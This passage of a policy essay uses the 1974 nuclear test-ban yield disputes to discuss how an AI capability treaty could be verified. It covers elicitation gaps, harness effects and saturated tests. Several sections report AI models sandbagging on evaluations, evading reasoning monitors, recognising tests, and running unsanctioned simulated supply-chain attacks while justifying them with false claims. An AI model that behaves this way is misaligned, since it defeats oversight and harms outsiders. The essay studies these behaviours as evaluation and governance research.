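The limits on extent and time come from the safeguards agreement, and the ninety days come from the escalator clause. The duty to suspend training burdens the party whose model crosses the threshold, which again gives that party a motive to hide the model. The clause would therefore need the rule that the naval powers improvised in 1938. If a party refuses to let evaluators test a model, the treaty should treat the model as having reached the threshold, but only for the purposes of the other party's rights. Otherwise a government could refuse a test to release itself from its own obligations.

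Whether two governments would sign this depends on who they think is ahead. If neither knows whose company will cross the threshold first, each has reason to accept a rule that restrains whichever does. A government confident of its lead would be agreeing to stop its own developers while its rival is allowed to catch up, so it would probably insist on an exit clause whose conditions it can judge for itself.

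## A treaty limit that had to be inferred: the 150-kiloton test ban

In 1938 the naval powers could not measure the Japanese ships. Fifty years later the United States had seismic records of hundreds of Soviet nuclear tests, but its officials and scientists were still arguing about whether some of those tests had exceeded a treaty limit.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited the yield, or explosive energy, of underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger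 raised the figure to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on it. That history openly criticises the officials who opposed a complete ban on testing. Both countries said they would observe the limit from 31 March 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990.

Detecting a 150-kiloton explosion and telling it apart from an earthquake were easy, but estimating its yield was "remarkably contentious", according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*.

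### From an explosion to a number of kilotons

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the rock around it and sends out a shock wave, which weakens with distance until it becomes an ordinary seismic wave. The fastest seismic waves, called P waves, travel through the body of the Earth by compressing and stretching the rock. Instruments thousands of kilometres away record the resulting motion of the ground. Analysts take the largest amplitude *A* in the first few seconds and the duration *T* of one cycle of the wave, and calculate a magnitude *m*:

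*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + a correction for distance

They average the magnitudes from many stations and convert the result into a yield *Y* with a second formula. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives its general form:

magnitude = *a* + *b* log₁₀*Y* + bias correction

The constants *a* and *b* have to come from explosions whose yields are already known. For the United States, that meant its own tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. The government classified its constants for P waves, but the study prints a formula for Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust:

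magnitude = 3.943 + 1.124 log₁₀*Y* − 0.0829 (log₁₀*Y*)²

This gives a magnitude of about 6.00 for a 150-kiloton test and 6.22 for a 300-kiloton test, so a test at twice the legal limit differs from one at the limit by less than a quarter of a magnitude unit. The P-wave magnitudes that individual stations report for a single explosion typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 units before analysts correct for local conditions, so the averaging matters a great deal.

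For P waves, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published their own formula for large explosions in Nevada:

log₁₀*Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95

Suppose that P waves from some other test site arrive stronger than those from Nevada by *d* magnitude units, for the same yield. The formula then overstates the yield by a factor of 10 to the power 1.25*d*. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2, and the estimate for such a test depends heavily on the size of the correction:

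| Correction *d* | Factor by which it reduces the yield | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 2.7 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 3.7 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 150 kilotons |

A few tenths of a magnitude unit thus separate a legal test from one at more than four times the limit.

### Why Nevada made Soviet tests look bigger

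The correction was necessary because the test sites differ in geology. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits P waves well. A bomb in Kazakhstan therefore sends a stronger signal around the world than the same bomb in Nevada, and a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates its yield.

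American scientists had evidence well before the treaty that the Nevada formula could overestimate the size of explosions elsewhere. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

After the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields far above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel unanimously accepted that the estimates needed a correction for bias. According to van der Vink and Paine, it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be relatively sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh put the official correction at 0.2, although evidence at the time already pointed to at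 least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk.

Intelligence analysts may reasonably prefer to overestimate an adversary, but someone deciding whether a state has broken a treaty should also care about mistaking a legal test for a violation. The low correction made that mistake more likely for tests near the limit. The panel's choice moved the burden of doubt onto the Soviet Union, although the treaty did not require this.

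### The charge of cheating and the case against it

In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. It repeated the charge in later reports, including one in March 1987 that described a number of Soviet tests as "a likely violation of legal obligations".

Critics of the treaty thought that even the small correction of 1977 was a political convenience. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation in March 1984, argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction rather than challenge Moscow directly. Tests that American specialists had put at around 300 kilotons then came out as compliant. The timing does look awkward, because by Evernden and Marsh's account, internal Defense Department studies had shown the bias in the early 1970s, and the government refused to accept their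 conclusions until 1977, when it already had apparent violations to explain. However, the Longshot result shows that nobody invented the bias to save the treaty.

The critics could also point out that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had magnitudes of about 5.8 during the first two years under the limit, and that the maximum then rose to about 6.2. By the Nevada formula, the maximum yield had roughly tripled. If the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit from the start, its largest later tests must have been far above it. But the early tests may have been small. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that a similar rise had occurred at the site in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union may have moved its large tests there from Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic.

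To determine the size of the correction, seismologists needed evidence that did not depend on the strength of P waves. One source was an explosion's surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and lose little energy to the hot rock deep under Nevada. In 1984, Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University published P-wave and surface-wave magnitudes for 33 Soviet tests and concluded that the largest tests under the treaty had been close to 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh used these magnitudes to estimate the yield of each test twice, once from each type of wave. Without a correction, the P-wave estimates were three to four times the surface-wave estimates, which corresponds to a bias of roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

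Arrival times gave a separate check, because the hot rock that weakens P waves also slows them. Soviet bulletins had listed for decades when waves reached a station at Semipalatinsk, and these times implied a bias of 0.45, give or take 0.02. The CIA's estimates of Soviet warheads also supported a larger correction than the official one. With the official correction, five large Arctic tests before 1976 had estimated yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 to 0.4 lowered the estimates to between 300 and 500 kilotons, which fitted warheads that the CIA believed the Soviet Union had deployed.

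Methods with different weaknesses agreed, which is strong evidence that the official correction was too small, but it does not prove that every test was legal. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated the largest Soviet tests at 155 to 195 kilotons, with a mean of about 175. They thought that a slightly larger bias, local rock properties or small errors in the formula could explain the excess, and argued that the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. This argument concerns motive, so it would not help a state accused of crossing a strict numerical limit.

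Sykes and his colleagues later used P waves to estimate the yields of the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986. Their estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged about 153. They used a correction of only 0.35, so their magnitudes or their formula must have differed from Evernden and Marsh's. Scientists who agreed that the Soviet Union was probably complying could still differ by some 20 kilotons about its largest tests, so they could disagree about whether a test near the limit had exceeded it.

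### How far above 150 is a violation?

American officials usually described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95 times out of 100. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, that range is 75 to 300, though there is a 50 percent chance that the true yield lies between 118 and 191. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, most seismologists thought that combining several kinds of seismic wave would reduce the factor to about 1.5, and that calibrating the Soviet site would reduce it to 1.3.

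If a test's estimated yield is 160 kilotons and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the true yield was above 150 is about 57 per cent with an uncertainty of a factor of two, and about 69 per cent with a factor of 1.3. In both cases, a tribunal would find a violation if it only had to decide whether one was more likely than not. If it wanted to be 97.5 per cent sure, it would need an estimate of 300 kilotons with the less accurate method, or 195 with the better one. The treaty set no standard of proof, so officials could call the same test a likely violation or no violation.

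The congressional study compares an estimate of 160 kilotons to a police radar reading of 58.7 miles per hour in a 55 zone. It suggests that an estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons to show that a violation had probably occurred.

A state that tests often will also eventually appear to exceed the limit, even if it complies. If it conducts twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and the other side measures them to within a factor of two, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will be measured at 225 kilotons or more. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the limit, and the same method put about as many American tests above it. Statistical studies of the whole series, including work at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found a pattern consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. For this sort of dispute,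 the series was much better evidence than any single test.

The Defense Department told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. This was true, but it made cheating sound easier than it was. If the errors are random, a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the chance of two such tests both being measured that low is about one in 1,600. A country could cheat safely only by exploiting a systematic error that it knew ran in its favour. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency went further and treated the uncertainty itself as evidence of cheating. He told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

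The two governments had allowed for some error because designers cannot predict the exact yield of a weapon. Under an understanding that accompanied the treaty when it went to the Senate in July 1976, one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, although they would be a cause for concern and either side could ask for consultations about them. Van der Vink and Paine report that people called this the "whoops" clause.

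The allowance covered a bomb that exploded with more force than its designers expected. Most of the dispute, however, was about whether the other side had wrongly measured bombs that were within the limit, which the allowance did not cover. The wording also did not define "slight" in kilotons or specify how to show that a breach was unintended. Still, ten apparent breaches between 1974 and 1988 come to less than one a year, so if they were real but small and accidental, the understanding would have excused most or all of them.

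### Measuring the same explosion together

The treaty's protocol contained a partial remedy: it required each side to provide geological data and the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area. The other side could then fit its formula to the local rock instead of relying on data from Nevada. But this exchange was due only on ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. The delay held back data that might have reassured them. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

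Declared yields would not have satisfied everyone, since a government could lie about them. The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield. The administration claimed this estimate was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. An error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the point where the cable is crushed could change the result by about 50 kilotons, so the method depended on precise drilling and the host country's cooperation.

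The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismic methods to do about as well as CORRTEX once someone had calibrated the Soviet test site. It suggested using CORRTEX for the calibration, after which foreign teams would no longer need to attend every test. The administration wanted to use CORRTEX for all tests above 50 kilotons. According to Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, some officials also liked CORRTEX because it can't detect a secret explosion, so negotiating over it would slow progress towards a complete test ban. In 1974 the US government had accepted an uncertainty factor of two as adequate for verification, but by the late 1980s it wanted 1.3, the figure it claimed for CORRTEX.

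Scientists from each country visited the other's test site in January 1988 to prepare a joint experiment, and the two sides then measured one explosion at each site. For the Nevada explosion, the American CORRTEX equipment gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, while measurements from distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty. It was probably right, since the method's error was large enough that a legal test could easily produce a reading of 163. But American officials were now excusing their own test with the argument seismologists had been making about Soviet tests, that a reading above the limit could be due to measurement error.

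Calibrating the site would also improve the yield estimates for earlier Soviet tests, because their seismic records still existed. A Soviet government that had been cheating would therefore have had good reason to refuse calibration, and some people took its consent as a sign of compliance. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent ones, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures. The sample was small, and the US government would not release the data from the joint experiment that might have enlarged it.

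In February 1990 the Bush administration softened its charge, replacing "likely violation" in its annual report with the statement that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The two governments completed new verification protocols, and on 25 September the Senate consented unanimously to ratification. Better measurement only partly explains this progress, because the Cold War was also ending.

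### What carries over to AI tests

Two governments planning an AI treaty could copy the joint experiment fairly closely. Each would test the same model on the same simulated networks, using its own harness and staff. If one team takes over eight of twenty networks and the other takes over four, they have found a difference between their methods before any legal obligation depends on it. They should do this before signing, or at least before ratification, since the test ban shows the risk of making calibration wait for a vote. They could also keep the weights of every model they test and full records of the attempts, so that they can correct earlier findings as their methods improve.

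An AI calibration would not last as long as a seismic one. The rock under Kazakhstan did not change between 1976 and 1988, but a difference measured with one model and two harnesses may disappear when either government changes its tools or a new model arrives. The two governments would therefore have to repeat the joint experiment regularly.

The tolerance for slight breaches needs more adaptation. A nuclear test that goes slightly over the limit is over in an instant, but a model that crosses a threshold keeps the capability, and anyone with a copy can use it again. Forgiving one or two crossings a year would therefore make little sense. The parties could instead set a band around the threshold, wide enough to cover a score's confidence interval, and hold consultations and a second test when a result falls within it. The test ban's drafters left "slight" undefined, but an AI treaty should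 state the band's width as a number.

The biggest difference is what the tests measure. A kiloton is a trillion calories of explosive energy. The two superpowers may have differed slightly over which energy to count, but each explosion released a definite amount. Surface waves, arrival times and crushed cables were all used to estimate that amount, so if two careful estimates disagreed, at least one was wrong and more work could show which.

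A model's ability to attack networks may not have a single true value. Two teams that allow different tools and numbers of attempts could report very different success rates without either making a mistake, and more data would not close the gap. If the treaty makes the score itself the trigger, the parties can estimate it as precisely as they are willing to pay for by repeating the test under the agreed protocol. That should make scores easier to agree on than explosive yields were for Washington and Moscow.

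## The elicitation gap: why a low score does not prove a low capability

Repeating a test makes its score more precise, but a precise score can still lie far below what the model can do. If the model in the example takes over the simulated network in one attempt out of ten, a thousand more attempts under the same protocol won't show how often it would succeed with a better harness or more time.

A model that takes over the network without help has shown that it can. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Evaluators call the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what the model can do the elicitation gap. If *s*(*p*) is the model's true success rate under protocol *p*, its capability *C* is the highest rate it reaches under any protocol that a realistic user could set up:

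*C* = max *s*(*p*)

A treaty's protocol is only one way to test a model. Apart from chance, a valid score under it can equal the model's best possible score under any protocol or fall short of it, but never exceed it. A clause triggered at 30 per cent has no effect on a model that scores 10 per cent under the treaty's protocol and 40 per cent under a better one. Leaked answers or a broken scoring script can inflate a score, but testers who do too little to draw out a model's abilities will only underestimate them, so a trigger based on scores will tend to miss models that have crossed the threshold.

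### What better testing adds

The model that succeeded once in ten attempts might have done better if the testers had:

- worded its instructions differently
- given it better tools, or a harness that kept more of its earlier work
- trained it further on similar tasks
- allowed more attempts, or told it which ones had failed
- let it work for longer
- switched off safeguards that blocked some of its actions

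Such choices can have a larger effect than replacing a model with its successor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this on some tasks in 2024, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved around 33 per cent of a set of real software faults with a simple harness. With the best public harness known to use the same model, it solved 62.2 per cent. The best harnesses often include advice specific to the test, such as separate prompts for isolating the fault and writing test cases, so some of that gain may come from the engineers' work rather than the model's ability.

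McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of a larger computing budget. They work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Each model made ten separate runs at every task, and in half of them it learned whether each answer was correct. The average gains over the usual budget varied enormously:

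| Test | Usual budget (upper end) | Extended budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

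A budget 625 times larger barely changed the medical scores, while one ten times larger added almost 12 points in mathematics. The mathematics figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models, but the pattern still suggests that a standard formula may not reliably correct a low score.

Letting the models submit more than one answer also raised their scores, by 6 points on the mathematics problems and 17 on the expert questions. The gain on the expert questions was 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 when they did not. A network attacker usually knows whether an attack has worked, so a test that withholds this information probably understates the danger.

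The researchers also used data from 71 hacking exercises, which are closer to the treaty example. All ten models tested were still improving when they reached the budget of 50 million tokens, so nobody knows how large the remaining gap was. Newer models also tended to make better use of large budgets. If drafters fixed a budget in 2026, tests that used it would probably understate the capabilities of 2028 models by more than those of today's models.

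### Two scores on the same day

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much the harness alone can matter. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but it has the advantage that the organisation behind it published results from two harnesses on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not fully public, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

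| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses earlier material when the conversation grows long, a process called compaction. OpenAI designed both features for its own models.

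About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why they matter. The low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had puzzled the company. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

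More money and effort would not have closed the gap between Astra's two scores. Its score of 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000 to obtain, and its score of 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000. Even a treaty that required testing "at maximum reasoning effort" would have understated Astra's capability by about 37 percentage points.

ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the comparable one, because every company's model faces the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter figure measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, and ARC Prize will now report both. The most widely shared comparison mixed the two. It set Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same mistake in its own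 launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent.

A capability trigger should use the higher figure, because it is meant to establish whether a model can do something dangerous, and an attacker would use whichever harness worked best. The Standard figure would be more useful for a clause about relative strength, such as one that lets a party depart from the cap if its rival's best model is twice as capable as its own.

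OpenAI investigated its low scores because it wanted higher ones. If a high score had meant suspending the model's training, the company would have had little reason to investigate a surprisingly low one. The two governments should therefore expect larger gaps between score and capability on treaty tests than on tests where companies want high scores, unless someone other than the company investigates the low scores.

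### With or without safeguards

Companies deploy their models with safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. Testing with the classifiers on measures the product that customers use, while testing with them off shows what the model would do for someone who had removed them.

AISI switched them off when it tested Astra before release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times, in which the model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise on named networks after earlier attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be open. The researchers tested whether Astra would attack outsiders, in particular by slipping malicious code into a public software project. Other language models simulated everything Astra touched, so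 it harmed nobody.

Astra completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake identity, so a larger budget might have produced higher rates. Wording mattered more. In ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs, but in 4 of 49 after the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope.

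A government could misuse these figures in a treaty dispute. The 29.2 per cent rate is just under the example's threshold of three in ten, but it measures how often the model attempted something forbidden in a simulation, not how often the attack would succeed against real software. It also does not describe the released product, since AISI ran no comparison with the classifiers on. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

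There are strong reasons for a treaty between states to test models without safeguards. The developer's government may be able to order the safeguards removed, and someone who steals the model's weights gets the model without the classifiers. A company could also pass a test with safeguards on and relax them a week later. However, if the treaty ignored safeguards altogether, companies would gain nothing under it by building good ones. The parties could use the score without safeguards to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and a second test with safeguards on to decide whether the developer may keep offering it to customers.

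Switching off the classifiers may not be enough, because developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. If testers count refusals as failures, the score can understate what the model is able to do. The protocol should either require a version of the model that does not refuse or exclude refused attempts from the score.

Testing models without safeguards can be dangerous. OpenAI describes an earlier AISI exercise in which the testers disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers "to measure underlying capability" and gave the models live internet access. AISI had meant to authorise attacks only on simulated networks, but the exercise produced 19 incidents, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. A treaty that requires tests without safeguards should also require strict isolation, even though an isolated model has fewer tools and may score lower.

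### When did the model cross the threshold?

Under the draft clause considered earlier, a party must suspend a model's training if the model reaches the threshold, which here is 30 per cent. Suppose that in March a panel tests a model under the agreed protocol, and it scores 13 per cent. In September an engineer changes two settings in the harness, and the same model scores 38 per cent. OpenAI reported roughly these scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, though they measure efficiency compared with human players and are not simple success rates.

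Nobody has changed the model since March. If the trigger is the capability itself, the model had crossed the threshold by March, and its developer's government has been in breach for six months, even though it ran the agreed test honestly and passed. The rival government could argue that its own right to depart from the cap also dates from March.

Dating the crossing from September, by contrast, could make a government responsible for something done by a person outside its control. The engineer may live in a third country and may have had access only to the service the company sells, never to the weights. Any old model could also trigger the treaty whenever somebody improved a harness.

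How to interpret a score depends largely on whether the harness revealed the model's ability or supplied it. The two ARC-AGI-3 settings only let the model keep and condense its own work, so they probably supplied little. A harness that contained a finished attack program and left the model to choose only when to run it would be at the other extreme. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own code, and attributes those results to the model and its tools together. The parties could allow general aids, such as memory and standard software, and exclude anything written to solve the test's own tasks.

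The simplest rule would date every legal effect from the determination. Neither government would be in breach for something nobody knew. But this rule rewards a government for not looking for high scores, so the treaty would need a separate duty to report any result above the threshold, from any harness, within a fixed number of days. A state would be in breach if it had such a result in March and did not report it. The state's developers should also have to hand over the harness they use themselves. OpenAI already used both missing settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, while the official test ran without them.

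The parties would also have to retest older models at regular intervals and whenever a much better harness appears. Some corrections will just fix ordinary testing errors. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that on 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after first publishing Astra's medical scores, OpenAI revised them because it had misconfigured the test.

If the determination comes late, there may also be little left to suspend. If the company finished training the model in March and published its weights in April, stopping training in September achieves nothing. For finished models, the legal effect would have to apply to something the state still controls, such as public access to the service or the training of a successor.

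### Underperformance on purpose

In the cases so far, testers missed a capability by accident, but a low score can also come from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer can arrange it, or a model can do it by itself. The developer has an obvious motive to sandbag if a treaty clause requires the owner of a dangerous model to suspend training.

Detecting hidden ability is difficult even with plenty of access to a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team of researchers prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, or concealed some of their ability, and another team tried to identify them. After up to 160 hours, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It accused all three honest models and declared one of the two sandbaggers the only model fit for release. With up to 80 more hours and permission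 to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The study used only ten models, counting an easier trial round, and a single team of testers, so its results don't give a general detection rate.

More encouragingly, a small amount of further training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models in the same experiment, though for one of them the researchers did not establish this until after the game. The training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

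The reason for a low score matters if the treaty panel has to accuse someone of cheating, but it matters much less for the trigger, which concerns what the model can do. If ten minutes of training raises a model's score from 10 per cent to 40, an attacker with the weights could do the same, even if the first score was not deliberately low. The panel could therefore ignore intent, apply a fixed amount of training to every model and use the resulting score. The amount has to be small, because enough training would teach the model the skill that the panel was trying to measure. The panel would also need to alter a copy of the model, and a government might well refuse to let a rival's experts do that.

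Models can also underperform when told to. OpenAI reports that Astra could sandbag on evaluations undetected by the systems that monitor its written reasoning, and that this reasoning is less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These results come mainly from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. They show that a dishonest developer could probably use the model this way, but not that Astra sandbags unprompted.

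A model would have to recognise a test before it could sandbag on its own initiative, and models are getting better at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. It scored each model on the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

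Some models also mention in their reasoning that they might be being tested. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. When a model doesn't mention the possibility, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised it, because models that do not reason in writing mention it less than 1 per cent of the time.

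A model that recognises a test does not necessarily sandbag on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research in which reasoning models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. Suspecting a test can also lead a model to show a dangerous ability rather than hide it. Astra sometimes justified its simulated attacks by claiming that the targets were fake, in one case on the false grounds that a 64-character code had only 63 characters. None of these studies gives a rate for spontaneous sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities, and the rate may be very low.

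Even so, the mere suspicion that a model recognises a test can stop an evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined for this reason to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A treaty panel might do the same, so the treaty should specify what follows if the panel makes no finding. Otherwise, the state whose model was not assessed will carry on as though the model had passed.

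### How a treaty could allow for the gap

The parties could set a minimum standard of elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes roughly the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise ties the resources for elicitation to those of the relevant attackers, though the reviewers wanted more detail on what those resources are. Specifying them is the main difficulty for a treaty, because a criminal gang might spend a few thousand dollars on a harness, while an intelligence agency might spend millions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that there is "no clear boundary" to how much elicitation testers should do, since further improvement is always possible.

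Testers could instead keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the doubling. Their hacking exercises involved 355 runs per model, so testing would have to continue if the last doubling produced more than one extra success. None of the ten models met this standard at 50 million tokens. States that adopted it in a treaty would be committing to pay for tests without knowing when they would end.

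A fixed list of test conditions is less ambitious but workable. It could require the developer's own harness, a minimum budget and number of attempts, a small amount of further training, and no classifiers. The parties would have to update the list often, and a score below the threshold would show only how the model performed under those conditions.

A safety margin below the threshold would cover some of what the list misses. The margin works better as a ratio than as a fixed number of points. Astra's two best scores differ by 37 points, and subtracting that gap from a threshold of 30 per cent gives a number below zero. Changing two settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and dividing the threshold by three would lower it to one success in ten. But a model with a true success rate of only 3 per cent would succeed at least once in ten attempts about a quarter of the time, so testers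 would need many more attempts to avoid false alarms. No ratio helps with a model that scores zero because its harness keeps wiping its memory. A margin therefore suits a review clause, where a false alarm only leads to a meeting, far better than an escape clause.

The parties could also agree that the higher of two valid results prevails, since one team's failure to elicit a capability does not refute another team's success. This rule would also remove the incentive to commission a weak test, because a government could overturn a high score only by showing that the test behind it was invalid.

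Counting the highest score from several tests would make false crossings more likely. If the threshold is three successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent has about a 32 per cent chance of crossing it by luck. If two teams test the model independently and the higher score counts, the chance of a false crossing rises to 54 per cent, and with five teams it is 86 per cent. A government that wanted a crossing could keep testing until it got one. The rule should therefore select the better protocol and then require a fresh run of it with more attempts. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30 successes, the same model would cross by luck only about 1 per cent of the time.

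## Saturated and contaminated tests

Running more attempts makes a score less dependent on luck, but it doesn't help if the tasks have become too easy or the model has already seen the answers. Suppose that two years after the treaty enters into force, every new model can take over all twenty simulated networks, and the parties have agreed at the review conference on a second threshold, for models that can defeat a network with professional defenders. The old test is now saturated, so a model that only just manages the twenty networks gets the same score as one that could shut down a power grid. Nobody can show that a model has crossed the second threshold, and the new clause never takes effect.

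Contamination has the opposite effect. If someone posts the solutions to the twenty networks online and a model is trained on them, it may take control of nine networks out of ten by repeating the published steps but fail against any network it hasn't seen. A panel that relies on the score would wrongly find that the model had crossed the threshold.

Saturated and contaminated tests can still support some conclusions. A model that fails even with the answers in its training data probably lacks the skill, unless the testers did a poor job of drawing it out. A perfect score on a saturated test shows that the model can do those tasks, which is enough if the treaty's threshold is no higher than that.

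### Tests that models have outgrown

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created the mathematics test FrontierMath in 2024 because models were mastering older tests. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. The best model at launch solved about 5 per cent of them, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades, according to an article on the Chinese technology site 量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated.

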